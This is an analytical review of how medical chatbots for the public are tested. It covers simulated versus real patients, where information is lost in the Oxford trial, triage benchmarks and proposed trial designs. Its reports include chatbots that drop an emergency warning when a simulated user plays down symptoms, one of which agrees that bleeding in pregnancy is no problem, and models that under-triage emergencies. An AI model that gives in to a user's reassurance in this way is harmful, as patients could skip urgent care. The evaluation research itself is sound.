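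Simulated users can react about as often as real users and still react in the wrong way. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations with ChatGPT and had LLMs write the user's next message. Real users pushed back in 20.5% of their replies when the chatbot had contradicted them and 8.2% when it had agreed with them. One of OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its pushback depended instead on whether the chatbot was right. After a contradiction, it objected to 21% of the positions that another LLM judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect, compared with 19% and 24% for real users.

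In a medical test, a simulated patient that objects mainly when the chatbot is wrong would make the chatbot look safer than it is, by giving it a chance to correct itself that real patients wouldn't. A person who is told that their brain hemorrhage is a tension headache has little reason to argue. Huang also found that simulators differ. Two of Anthropic's models changed their behavior after a contradiction about as much as real users did, but they pushed back far too often overall, in up to half of their replies.

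Expert judgments that a simulated patient seems real are weak evidence that it is realistic. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) built 44 virtual patients with GPT-4o for *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, and people trying to identify the virtual patients' replies did worse than chance. Experts may also disagree about what is realistic. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared replies from two patient simulators, and their overall agreement was 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.48 on cases within their areas of confidence.

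Simulated patients can be believable individually but too similar as a group. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 LLMs fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients and compared them with real people who had the same total score. The real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the LLMs' answers. On a depression questionnaire, real people with high scores answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of the items, because someone can be severely depressed and still sleep well. The simulated patients did so for at most 4.5% of the items and reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. The Oxford scenarios fixed the symptoms in advance, so this sameness would show up in which symptoms the simulated patients mentioned and how they described them.

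### Making simulated patients more like people

LLMs that simulate users are unrealistically cooperative by default, but researchers can instruct them to be more difficult. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with three health chatbots on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya. The researchers instructed the simulated users to play down their symptoms or resist advice. Local staff compared the simulated users with earlier conversations and corrected them over several rounds. The chatbots typically recognized an emergency at first, then backed down when the user made light of it. One agreed that a pregnant woman's bleeding was not a problem because it had followed intercourse.

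The two lead authors work for a company that provides such simulations, but a transcript like that is worrying regardless of who produced it. The study's method is good for finding possible failures, but it can't show how often they happen to real patients, because the researchers decided how often the simulated patients would play down their symptoms.

Researchers can also make a simulated patient communicate less clearly. When *VeriSim* (2026) did this, the medical LLMs it tested lost about 16 to 22 points. A team could presumably adjust the amount of confusion until the Oxford simulation scored 34% instead of 60.7%, but matching the average wouldn't make the mistakes occur where real participants make them. When *The Average Patient* added enough random noise to make simulated answers as varied as real ones, the relationships between symptoms almost stopped resembling those in real people.

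Prompting simulators to act more like people has had mixed results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers from written instructions, much as the Oxford participants played patients. People's messages were short 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and simulators tended to supply all the details at once. The AI agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with some simulators. The researchers then wrote a prompt based on these findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations.

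Real data seem to help more than instructions. In *The Average Patient*, having the model put a real person's symptom profile into words restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation in interviews. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the users' side of about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. They argue that LLMs trained to be good assistants simulate users poorly because they have learned to be complete and orderly. When UserLM-8b played the user in coding and mathematics tasks, GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

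A simulated patient isn't necessarily more realistic because chatbots score lower with it. Zhou and colleagues included UserLM-8b among their 31 simulators, and it scored 62.0 for resemblance to people, lower than GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. AI agents did worse with it than with people, which the researchers attributed to its trouble following a complicated role. A confused simulated patient could likewise reproduce the Oxford participants' low scores for reasons unrelated to how people describe pain.

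Training the simulator on the same kind of task it will perform is more promising. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on their participants' conversations about 60% of the questions, then had it play the user on the rest. The correlation with real results rose from about 0.4 to between 0.63 and 0.65, which means the simulation accounted for about 40% of the variation between questions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports a similar result from using simulated users to train chatbots. Invented personas helped, but a simulator tuned on human conversations helped more.

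The Oxford trial's 1,800 public conversations would allow a similar attempt for medical self-assessment. Researchers could train a simulated patient on nine scenarios, have it predict the participants' results on the tenth, and repeat this with each scenario left out in turn. Ten predictions would be a weak test, but a fairer one than checking the simulator on cases it had trained on. A more serious problem for testing current chatbots is that the trial's chatbots seldom asked questions, so the data contain few examples of how a person with a sudden headache answers when asked how quickly it came on.

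## Reading the conversations to see where information was lost

The researchers saved every conversation, which let them compare each one with the scenario the user had read and the answer the user gave afterwards. Information could be lost if the user didn't mention a symptom, the chatbot didn't suggest a fitting illness, or the user left a suggested illness out of the answer.

### GPT-4o's losses, step by step

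GPT-4o is the model with the fullest set of published figures. The Decoder gives the first number below and VentureBeat the other two.

| Stage | Relevant condition named | Share kept from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the full scenario | 94.7% | – |
| GPT-4o talks with a user | 65.7% | 69% |
| The user gives a final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 53% |

The last figure is a ceiling because 34.5% is the score of the best chatbot arm, which may not have been GPT-4o's. Multiplying the steps gives

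0.947 × 0.694 × 0.525 ≈ 0.345.

The two drops are about the same size in percentage points, 29 and 31, but the second is proportionally larger. If GPT-4o had done as well in conversation as it did with the full scenario, and users had adopted its correct suggestions at the same rate, the final share would have been 0.947 × 0.525, or about 50%, barely above the control group's 47.0%. So even if a chatbot got every relevant fact from its users, they might still do only about as well as people using a search engine. If GPT-4o had instead done no better in conversation, but users had written down every correct suggestion, the share would have been at least 65.7%. Results were similar for the other two models. According to heise online, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 65% to 73% of conversations.

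The first drop has several causes. Some users left out symptoms, and sometimes GPT-4o misjudged the symptoms it was given. Other users may never have asked what the illness was. A user who asked only whether to go to the hospital could get excellent advice without a diagnosis, and the conversation would still count as a loss.

The second drop probably understates how often users passed over a correct suggestion, because some of them would have known the answer anyway. If one in ten users whose chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition still wrote one down, they would account for 3.4 of the 34.5 percentage points, and the adoption rate would fall from 53% to (34.5 − 3.4) ÷ 65.7, or about 47%.

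The steps also depend on each other. GPT-4o presumably did best with easy scenarios and careful users, who were also most likely to recognize a good suggestion. A better chatbot would add successes mainly in harder scenarios and with vaguer users, so the 50% above is probably optimistic.

All of this concerns identifying the illness. Unfortunately, news reports of the trial don't give the share of conversations in which the chatbot recommended the right level of care, and an error there does more harm than a wrong diagnosis.

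### Choosing among the suggestions

The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, and users' final answers contained an average of 1.33. Published accounts differ on which of these sets was about one-third correct. The Decoder gives that figure for the conditions users chose, while Digital Health Insights' *Are AI chatbots worth it when patients aren't getting the right answers?* (2026) reports that 34% of the chatbots' suggestions were correct.

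The second version fits the other numbers better. If 34% of the average 2.21 suggestions per conversation were correct, the average conversation contained 0.75 correct ones, which is about right if 65% to 73% of conversations had at least one and a few had two. If a third of the average 1.33 conditions users named were correct, the average response contained 0.44 correct conditions. But only about 34% of responses contained any, so nearly a third of those would have had to name two correct conditions, which is unlikely when most people named only one condition. The share of conditions named by users that were correct was probably nearer a quarter.

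Users named an average of 1.33 conditions, about 60% of the 2.21 the chatbots suggested. If they had picked that many at random from the suggestions, they would have kept a correct one roughly 60% of the time. With GPT-4o, they kept a correct one at most 53% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the averages cover all three chatbots and users may have thought of some conditions themselves. Still, there is no sign that users could tell the good suggestions from the bad. Bean and colleagues similarly report that replies often mixed good and bad information and users struggled to separate them.

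In one conversation that Amelung and colleagues reprint, a participant writing as an exhausted new mother had already read that her symptoms were common in angina and heart attacks. When she asked for every condition that could explain them, the chatbot listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anemia and low blood sugar, in no stated order. When she asked whether her situation was urgent, it replied that this depended on a full understanding of her symptoms and history, then suggested her healthcare provider or an urgent care clinic. If this was the anemia scenario, the conversation counts as a success at the middle stage of the chain, because the chatbot named the right condition. But it gave her no reason to prefer anemia to dehydration, even though she had told it that she looked pale, which is a sign of anemia.

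Adam Mahdi told Science News that people tend to give out information slowly rather than all at once, and that partial information easily distracts chatbots. Digital Health Insights adds that new details partway through a conversation sometimes changed a chatbot's output. A user could therefore read a correct suggestion in the first reply and a different one in the third, and reasonably believe the later one.

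### Stomach pains after a takeaway

A participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about "severe stomach pains lasting up to an hour" that could cause vomiting and seemed "to coincide with a takeaway". Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer.

According to VentureBeat, the message left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. It did include the word "severe", but that is vague. In a conversation from Amelung and colleagues, another participant with abdominal pain conveyed much more by writing that it left them curled up. Omitting the location was more serious. Gallstone pain is usually felt in the upper abdomen, often under the ribs on the right, and can spread to the back or right shoulder, whereas "stomach" in everyday English covers everything from the ribs to the hips.

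The Star is only partly fair in presenting this conversation as an example of user error. The message still mentioned pain in bouts of up to an hour, vomiting, and a link with takeaway food, which is often fatty and so a well-known trigger for gallstone attacks. A GP given the same information would probably have thought of gallstones and asked where it hurt, but Command R+ gave an answer without asking.

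Asking a question would not have been enough by itself. In another conversation in Amelung and colleagues, the user complained of a pain in the tummy, and the chatbot asked whether they had eaten something that disagreed with them or been feeling stressed. Both questions pointed towards a harmless cause. The user replied that the pain was bad, lasted up to an hour and seemed to follow big meals. The chatbot put this down to eating too much or too quickly, and recommended smaller meals and a walk. The two expert raters marked the conversation positively for sensitivity and for involving the user.

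### Two descriptions of one headache

The best-known pair of conversations is about the student's headache, and The Star prints both messages. One participant told GPT-4o about a "terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache. It recommended resting in a dark, quiet room, drinking fluids, taking an over-the-counter painkiller, and seeing a healthcare professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

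The other participant wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", repeated that it came on suddenly, and said they had trouble concentrating, had a stiff neck and couldn't stand the light. This participant ended the message by asking what to do. GPT-4o replied that the cause could be meningitis or a brain hemorrhage and that the user needed emergency care at once.

"Very, very small words make very big differences," Andrew Bean said of the pair. "Suddenly" is medically important, and a doctor would also have given more urgent advice on hearing it. But the first reply is alarming, because a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is a standard warning of meningitis. The first participant had already said enough to deserve emergency advice. A tally that assigns each failure to one side would have to blame either the participant, who left out an important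 fact, or GPT-4o, which misjudged the facts it had, even though both made mistakes.

Mahdi told Science News that nobody knows why the change in wording altered the advice so much. Chance may be part of the reason, since each participant saw only one of the replies GPT-4o might have given. The messages also differ in at least four ways: the speed of onset, the phrase "worst ever", the mention of trouble concentrating and the direct question about what to do.

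Researchers could separate the effects of the four differences without recruiting anybody. They would write 16 versions of the message, one for each combination of the differences, send each version 100 times and count the replies that recommend emergency care. If the speed of onset mattered most, the count would be much higher for the eight versions that mention it.

### Half of thirty conversations

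To find out how common such failures were, the team read 30 conversations by hand. According to Nature Asia, participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. The Star reports that about half the time, users appeared to be responsible for the mistakes because they gave too little detail or the wrong symptoms.

If that means 15 of the 30, the margin of error is

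1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percentage points either way. The true share across all 1,800 conversations could be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. Users' omissions might explain a third of the failures, which would make the chatbots the main problem, or two-thirds of them. If some of the 30 conversations went well and "half" refers only to the others, the range is wider still. Getting it down to 5 points either way would take about 385 conversations. They are mostly short, and the team has plenty more.

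A larger sample would still require judgment. A reader who knows that the answer is gallstones will notice the missing location at once, and it will seem like the obvious cause of what went wrong. Amelung and colleagues reduced this kind of hindsight by not telling their two raters which chatbot had written the replies or whether the user had chosen the right course of action. The raters still disagreed at first on some points, such as whether a chatbot's failure to reply was a technical fault or hostility. Readers counting errors could list what was missing from a conversation before learning the user's answer.

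The choice of categories can matter more than either problem. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), researchers hand-coded 943 consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to reach the right diagnosis.

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The model hedged or fell back on general advice about tests, despite having enough information | 40% |
| The model never asked the few decisive questions | 30% |
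| The model stopped at a broad label when the case supported a specific illness | 13% |
| The model never gave a usable diagnosis | 9% |

Because there are so many consultations, the margin of error on the larger shares is only about 3 percentage points. But none of the four categories is user error. Under this scheme, the gallstones conversation would count as the chatbot's failure to ask for a fact, while the press account of the Oxford trial describes it as the user's failure to mention that same fact.

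### Who should supply the missing facts?

Digital Health Insights argues that a tool is only as valuable as its user, and that people without clinical training still need a "significant amount of education and support" to use chatbots for their health. Ute Schmid similarly holds that users lack medical knowledge and practice in writing queries. The trial partly supports this view, since participants had the scenario in front of them and some still left out facts they had just read. A few habits would help with most illnesses, such as saying where it hurts, when it started, how quickly it came on and what makes it worse. People could learn these in a few minutes and use them with any chatbot, including one that asks no questions.

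Bean thinks the burden should not necessarily fall on users, and the trial paper, as quoted by The Decoder, expects a medical LLM for the public to be "proactive in managing and requesting information". The best argument for this is that users need medical knowledge to know which facts matter. Someone who could tell that how quickly a headache came on matters more than last week's exams would need the chatbot less. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes a related argument, that missed warning signs and false reassurance may arise before anyone has properly defined the problem. Paid volunteers are not the only people who leave out details. In *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues found instances of incomplete context in a collection of 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots.

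*CARE-Bench* (2026) suggests that the best reply to a vague first message may be a few targeted questions with a brief safety warning, instead of a long answer that mixes self-care, emergencies and questions. Kerstin Denecke of the Bern University of Applied Sciences goes further, telling heise online that a medical chatbot should take a structured history and should not make a diagnosis. A chatbot built that way might send the student straight to the hospital without helping him name a relevant condition, so it would do well on one of the trial's two outcomes and poorly on the other.

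Others don't blame the users or the chatbots alone. Nathalie Volkheimer told VentureBeat that when customers don't do what a business wants, the business should never blame them and should start by investigating why. In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, the surgeon Gezzer Ortega attributes the failure to the interaction between people and AI. He wants systems that help people ask better questions and interpret the answers, and clinicians who educate patients.

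For the first step, changing the chatbot seems better than teaching users to describe their symptoms. A company can change its product for every user at once, while lessons reach a few people and are hard to remember in pain. But better questions from the chatbot or better descriptions from the user would do little about the second step, where users didn't use about half of GPT-4o's correct suggestions. For that, the chatbot probably needs to give fewer possibilities, a reason for preferring one of them and a plain statement of where to go.

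### Randomizing the questions and the form of the answer

Reading conversations can suggest a cause but can't show what would have happened without it. Comparing users who gave full descriptions with users who didn't can't show this either, because people who mention that a headache came on suddenly may do so because they know it matters, and they might have done better with any source.

The easiest direct test is to replay a saved conversation with one change. Researchers could add "under my ribs on the right" to the gallstones message and send both versions to Command R+ many times. If gallstones appeared in 10% of replies to the original and 80% of replies to the new version, the missing location would explain most of that chatbot's failure. The replay would not show whether the user would have believed the better reply.

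To test a suspected cause, researchers need to assign it at random in a study with people. Two existing studies come close. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomized how a chatbot questioned people, but they scored the chatbot's diagnosis rather than the user's decision. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) changed the questions and the screen layout together. A trial with one model and four arms could test the questions and the form of the answer separately.

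| | Usual form of answer | Short, ranked answer |
|---|---|---|
| **No added questions** | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
| **Targeted questions before any advice** | Arm 3 | Arm 4 |

The researchers would compare arms 3 and 4 with arms 1 and 2 to measure the effect of the questions, and arms 2 and 4 with arms 1 and 3 to measure the effect of the form. Every response counts in both comparisons. With 600 independent responses per arm, each comparison has 1,200 on each side, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points instead of the 5.6 points when comparing two single arms. It is harder to find out whether the two changes work especially well together, because the margin for that is about 8 points.

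The researchers would record every stage of the chain in each arm. If missing facts are the main problem, the questions should raise the share of conversations in which the chatbot names a relevant condition. If presentation is the main problem, the ranked answer should improve users' final answers while that share stays about the same.

To test the second step, whether users adopt a correct answer, every participant could read a scenario and a prepared reply that contained the right condition, with only the form of the reply varying at random. Comparing how often users adopted the answer in conversations where the chatbot got the illness right would be less reliable. The questions would change which users ended up in that group, probably by adding some of the vaguer ones, so the groups would no longer match.

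Besides collecting facts, questions lengthen the conversation, and one like "Did it come on suddenly?" hints to the user that a sudden headache is serious. An extra arm in which the chatbot asked the same number of general questions, such as ones about food and stress, would show whether the content of the questions matters or just the added attention. The doctors would also have to include answers to likely questions, such as whether the pain spreads to the shoulder, in each scenario.

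## Other ways to run the test

The Oxford researchers gave separate groups of people different sources of help and compared their answers. Other teams have asked the same people twice, compared two versions of one chatbot, recruited patients who were actually ill, or used no human participants. These designs avoid some of the Oxford trial's weaknesses but introduce others.

### Asking people before and after they see advice

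Researchers can ask people for a decision, show them advice and then ask again. Kopka, Wang and colleagues did this in their German trial of ChatGPT and Ada. Each participant read one of 27 cases based on what real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. The share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice and stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT's.

Ada helped most clearly in mild cases. People judged 13.1% of the self-care cases correctly before seeing its advice and 36.9% afterwards, whereas ChatGPT's advice made them less accurate on these cases. The researchers also interviewed 24 people who used one of the two systems. One had been fairly sure a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Others said that when they saw so many possible causes, they would go to a doctor quickly.

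Asking twice makes a trial more precise, because each person's second answer is compared with their own first one. In the ChatGPT group, only 50 of 299 participants changed their choice, so the margin of error on the change in accuracy is at most

1.96 × √50 ÷ 299 ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points. Two separate groups of 299, one with advice and one without, would have had a margin of about 8 points.

The drawback of asking people twice is that the first answer can affect the second. Someone who has decided to stay at home may stick to that choice despite good advice. People may also improve by thinking about the case again, and the German trial had no group that answered twice without advice. But thinking again should have helped both groups equally, and only the Ada group improved.

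A larger limitation is that participants in this trial never typed anything, because the researchers pasted the whole case into ChatGPT and showed them the reply. The trial therefore tests only what people do with the advice. It skips the step where people describe the case to the chatbot, which is where information was first lost in the Oxford trial. Even with complete cases, ChatGPT's replies didn't raise accuracy, which suggests that teaching people to describe their symptoms better would not be enough.

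In a trial in China, participants typed their own queries. The registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2025), gives an enrollment of 6,360. Each participant read one of 48 cases, listed up to three possible causes and chose one of four levels of care. They then used either the Chinese LLM DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The rules barred the search group from using chatbots, which makes the comparison cleaner than Oxford's but less like what people do at home.

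The number of cases is the trial's main strength. It used 48 cases, nearly five times the Oxford trial's ten, with about 66 people per group for each case, close to the Oxford trial's 60 responses. If the gap between the groups varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the average gap would be about 4.4 points with 48 cases and 10.7 with ten. The team also gave the cases to 33 physicians, whose scores could show how many reference answers are debatable.

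The exclusion rules in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* are a serious weakness. They set a minimum time of 180 seconds for the search group and 360 seconds for the DeepSeek group, so a participant who finished in five minutes would be kept in the search group but excluded from the DeepSeek group. Some difference may be reasonable because a conversation takes longer than a search, but the rule can still undo the balance that random assignment created. The team also excluded answers such as "don't know", even though failing to reach an answer is one of the outcomes a trial like this should count.

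The trial finished on July 1, 2025, and the team first submitted its registry entry that November, so readers can't use the entry to check whether the team chose the outcomes before seeing the data. The entry contains no results, and the team doesn't appear to have published any elsewhere.

### Comparing two versions of one chatbot

To find out which features make a chatbot useful, researchers can give one model different sets of instructions instead of comparing different models.

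Breda and colleagues tested five versions of a chatbot with 13,917 people who described their own symptoms in the Fitbit app. One version, Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no instructions, let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information, either with standard questions that doctors use or with questions the model chose. A list of five suggestions counted as accurate if it included the right illness. On average, the four versions' accuracy was 27.57% higher than the user-led version's. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

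This is good evidence that a chatbot should ask questions before it suggests an illness. However, the researchers could check accuracy only for the 1,228 people, about 9% of the total, who reported a diagnosis from a clinician. Someone whose cough cleared up without treatment, for example, had no diagnosis to compare.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a different use of chatbots, helping US adults prepare for real medical appointments. All participants used Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same app. The control version had minimal instructions, while two structured versions gathered background, explained what to expect, provided health information, suggested questions for the clinician and wrote a summary. Participants couldn't see the instructions, so their expectations about the type of chatbot were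 less likely to influence the comparison.

In a survey straight after the conversation, 73.8% of respondents who used the structured version felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain chatbot. Clinicians rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive throughout, compared with 50.6% of the plain ones, and found no significant difference in safety. The clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants' ratings, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a chatbot gave good advice.

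Tan and colleagues randomized 5,960 people but analyzed only 802. Most of the others never started a conversation. The later exclusions are more worrying because some depended on what happened after people began using their assigned version. The researchers excluded 63% of the conversations with the plain chatbot and 54% of those with the structured versions, mostly because they were empty or not about health. Among the remaining conversations, 22.0% of the plain ones and 12.0% of the structured ones concerned a primary care visit for an acute problem. Such a gap would rarely arise by chance, but an LLM inferred the type of visit from each conversation, and the structured versions may have given it more information.

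Only 59 people reported having seen a clinician by the follow-up two weeks later, too few to show whether feeling prepared made any difference at the appointment. About 72% of those who used a structured version had raised the topics they had prepared, compared with 69% of those who used the plain chatbot.

Both studies come from Google, which makes Gemini, and neither had a group without a chatbot. They can help a developer choose between designs but don't show that either is better than a search engine.

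### Studying people with real symptoms

Researchers who test a chatbot on sick people have to protect them from bad advice. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) recruited 100 adults who already had an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient had a typed conversation with AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro that asks about symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. A physician watched every conversation live, could interrupt it, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards.

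The physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. That is reassuring, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out rare dangers. If 3% of such conversations really needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would still be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers looked up the final diagnoses in the patients' records. AMIE's list had included the right diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three suggestions had in 75%. These are strong results for a system that had to get the facts from patients itself. But the clinic had sent AMIE's suggestions to each patient's doctor before the visit, so they could have influenced the diagnoses later used to score AMIE. A diagnosis from an independent doctor who hadn't seen the conversation would have been a better reference.

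The study also can't show whether AMIE would send someone with a brain hemorrhage to the hospital, because clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care. It had no comparison group either. *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025) registers a trial that would have one, randomly assigning outpatients at a Chinese hospital to use an LLM before their visit or to receive usual care. Like the AMIE patients, these outpatients have already decided to see a doctor, which is the decision the Oxford trial studied.

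Public websites reach people earlier. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free symptom checker. Visitors chose either a questionnaire or a chat that used an LLM to interpret what they wrote. The same diagnostic software produced the advice in both. Among people who answered a question about their plans, 34.3% of chat users intended to follow the advice, compared with 29.2% of questionnaire users.

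That difference is hard to interpret. Visitors chose which version to use, and 31.2% of chat users answered the question about their plans, compared with 5.9% of questionnaire users. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but not for how worried people were or how much they already trusted chatbots. The study also comes from Infermedica, the company that runs the website.

Its finding about ambulances matters more for the Oxford trial. Of the chat users who answered and had been advised to call an ambulance, only 11.5% intended to do so. Some visitors may have invented symptoms to try out the website, but people with real symptoms may still be much slower to act than volunteers who only have to select "ambulance" on a screen.

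Actors let researchers test serious illnesses without putting anyone at risk. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), ten resident physicians played patients in 20 scenarios over video. They presented each scenario to three AI systems and a primary care physician in random order. Unlike volunteers given only a written case, the residents could also act out physical signs. But physicians already know which symptoms matter, so this method mostly doesn't test the problem that made the Oxford participants' conversations go wrong.

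### Newer chatbots, tested without participants

No published trial appears to have tested whether a model released in 2026 helps the public make better decisions than their usual sources do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies on symptom assessment and self-care, most of which relied on people's own reports of use and opinions. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* included four studies, none of which tested an LLM. The evidence on newer models therefore comes mainly from tests where researchers supply the patient's words.

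*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* has attracted the most attention, because OpenAI's tool under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), three physicians set the right urgency for 60 cases using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. ChatGPT Health also over-triaged 64.8% of the cases suitable for home care, according to *CARE-Bench*.

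The test resembled an exam in that ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four lettered levels of care, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally have asked a question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) investigated how much this format affected the results. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

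| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, as in the original test | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The answer format hardly changed the overall score, but it tripled the rate of missed emergencies. In the free-text replies that counted as misses, the models usually told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if they had certain warning signs. Two LLMs scored this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which was one level too low. When the models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they usually chose the emergency department.

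The emergency figures also rest on very few cases. The original 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses, which cover four cases: two descriptions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses (88%) and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (16%). Sixteen versions of a case can show whether race or family pressure changes the advice, but they provide little evidence about emergencies in general.

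Fraile Navarro and colleagues first argued that the format caused the failures, rather than the models' ability, but they have since narrowed that claim. In an earlier experiment with 17 cases of their own, patient-style conversations had raised accuracy by 6.4 points. On one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it in all 25 free-text replies. With the original 60 cases, free text made the results slightly worse. A test's format can evidently make a model look safer or more dangerous.

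The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region, so these results don't rule out faults in ChatGPT Health itself. The format also doesn't explain every error, since the six models usually under-triaged the version of the asthma case without test results in all four formats. The clinician who reviewed a sample of the replies disagreed with the official answer to that case, so the answer key could partly explain those errors.

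The newer models scored 81.8%, and the Oxford trial's chatbots scored 56.3% alone on disposition, but the two results don't show how much better the newer models are at triage. The newer models had only four levels to choose from, and 24 of the 60 cases accepted either of two. Random guessing would score 35% on that test and 20% on Oxford's.

The evidence is clearer that newer models ask more questions. The Oxford trial's chatbots seldom did, whereas 37% of the free-text replies in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' main experiment included at least one direct question. The rate ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. But when *CARE-Bench* revealed patients' symptoms in stages to 11 models, the models often gave advice too early. When the right next step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so, even after the researchers had told the models to be brief,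 safe and action-oriented.

Instructions can also change the advice a chatbot gives. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told GPT-5.3 Instant to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needed care. It scored 90.0% with that instruction and 74.2% on the same messages without it. The higher score comes from a single run, but it suggests that a trial should test a chatbot both with and without good instructions.

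Tests like these leave out the person who has to act on the reply. If a chatbot says "Be seen today, and go to the emergency department if it gets worse," a scorer has to guess which level of care the patient would choose, whereas the Oxford researchers could ask the participant.

### Which objections each design meets

The table compares the designs on five common objections to studies of medical chatbots.

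| Study | Used people's own health concerns | Had a comparison without an LLM | Let people write their own messages | Scored people's decisions against a right answer | Used more than ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford trial | No | Yes, usual sources | Yes | Yes | No |
| German trial | No | Yes, Ada and people's first answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese trial (no results yet) | No | Yes, a search engine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
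| Breda and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tan and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Marecka and colleagues | Yes | Yes, a questionnaire | Yes | No, only their intentions | Yes |
| ChatGPT Health test | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Some studies looked at people's own health concerns, but only studies that used written cases scored people's decisions. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji calls performance in real-world triage the "litmus test" for these tools. Written cases are still the better place to start, because they can include emergencies safely.

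### Outline of a follow-up trial

A follow-up could keep the Oxford trial's central comparison but use a current model and many more scenarios. Three arms would be enough.

| Arm | What participants would use |
|---|---|
| Usual sources | Anything they would use at home, with a record of what they consulted |
| Plain chatbot | A widely used current model with its ordinary settings |
| Interviewing chatbot | The same model, instructed to ask for missing facts and then recommend one level of care, with a short reason |

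Comparing the plain chatbot with usual sources would show whether today's chatbots help, and comparing the two chatbots would show whether better instructions make a difference. Finding out whether the questions or the clearer answer helped more would take a separate experiment.

Doctors would write 96 new scenarios, 24 for each of four levels of care: self-care, a routine appointment, same-day care and emergency care. A separate panel would independently rate each scenario's urgency, and the researchers would accept either of two neighboring levels only where the panel was divided. Each scenario would come with prepared answers to likely questions, and participants could open an answer only when a chatbot asked one of those questions. The researchers would keep the scenarios private until the trial ended, so that no model could have trained on them.

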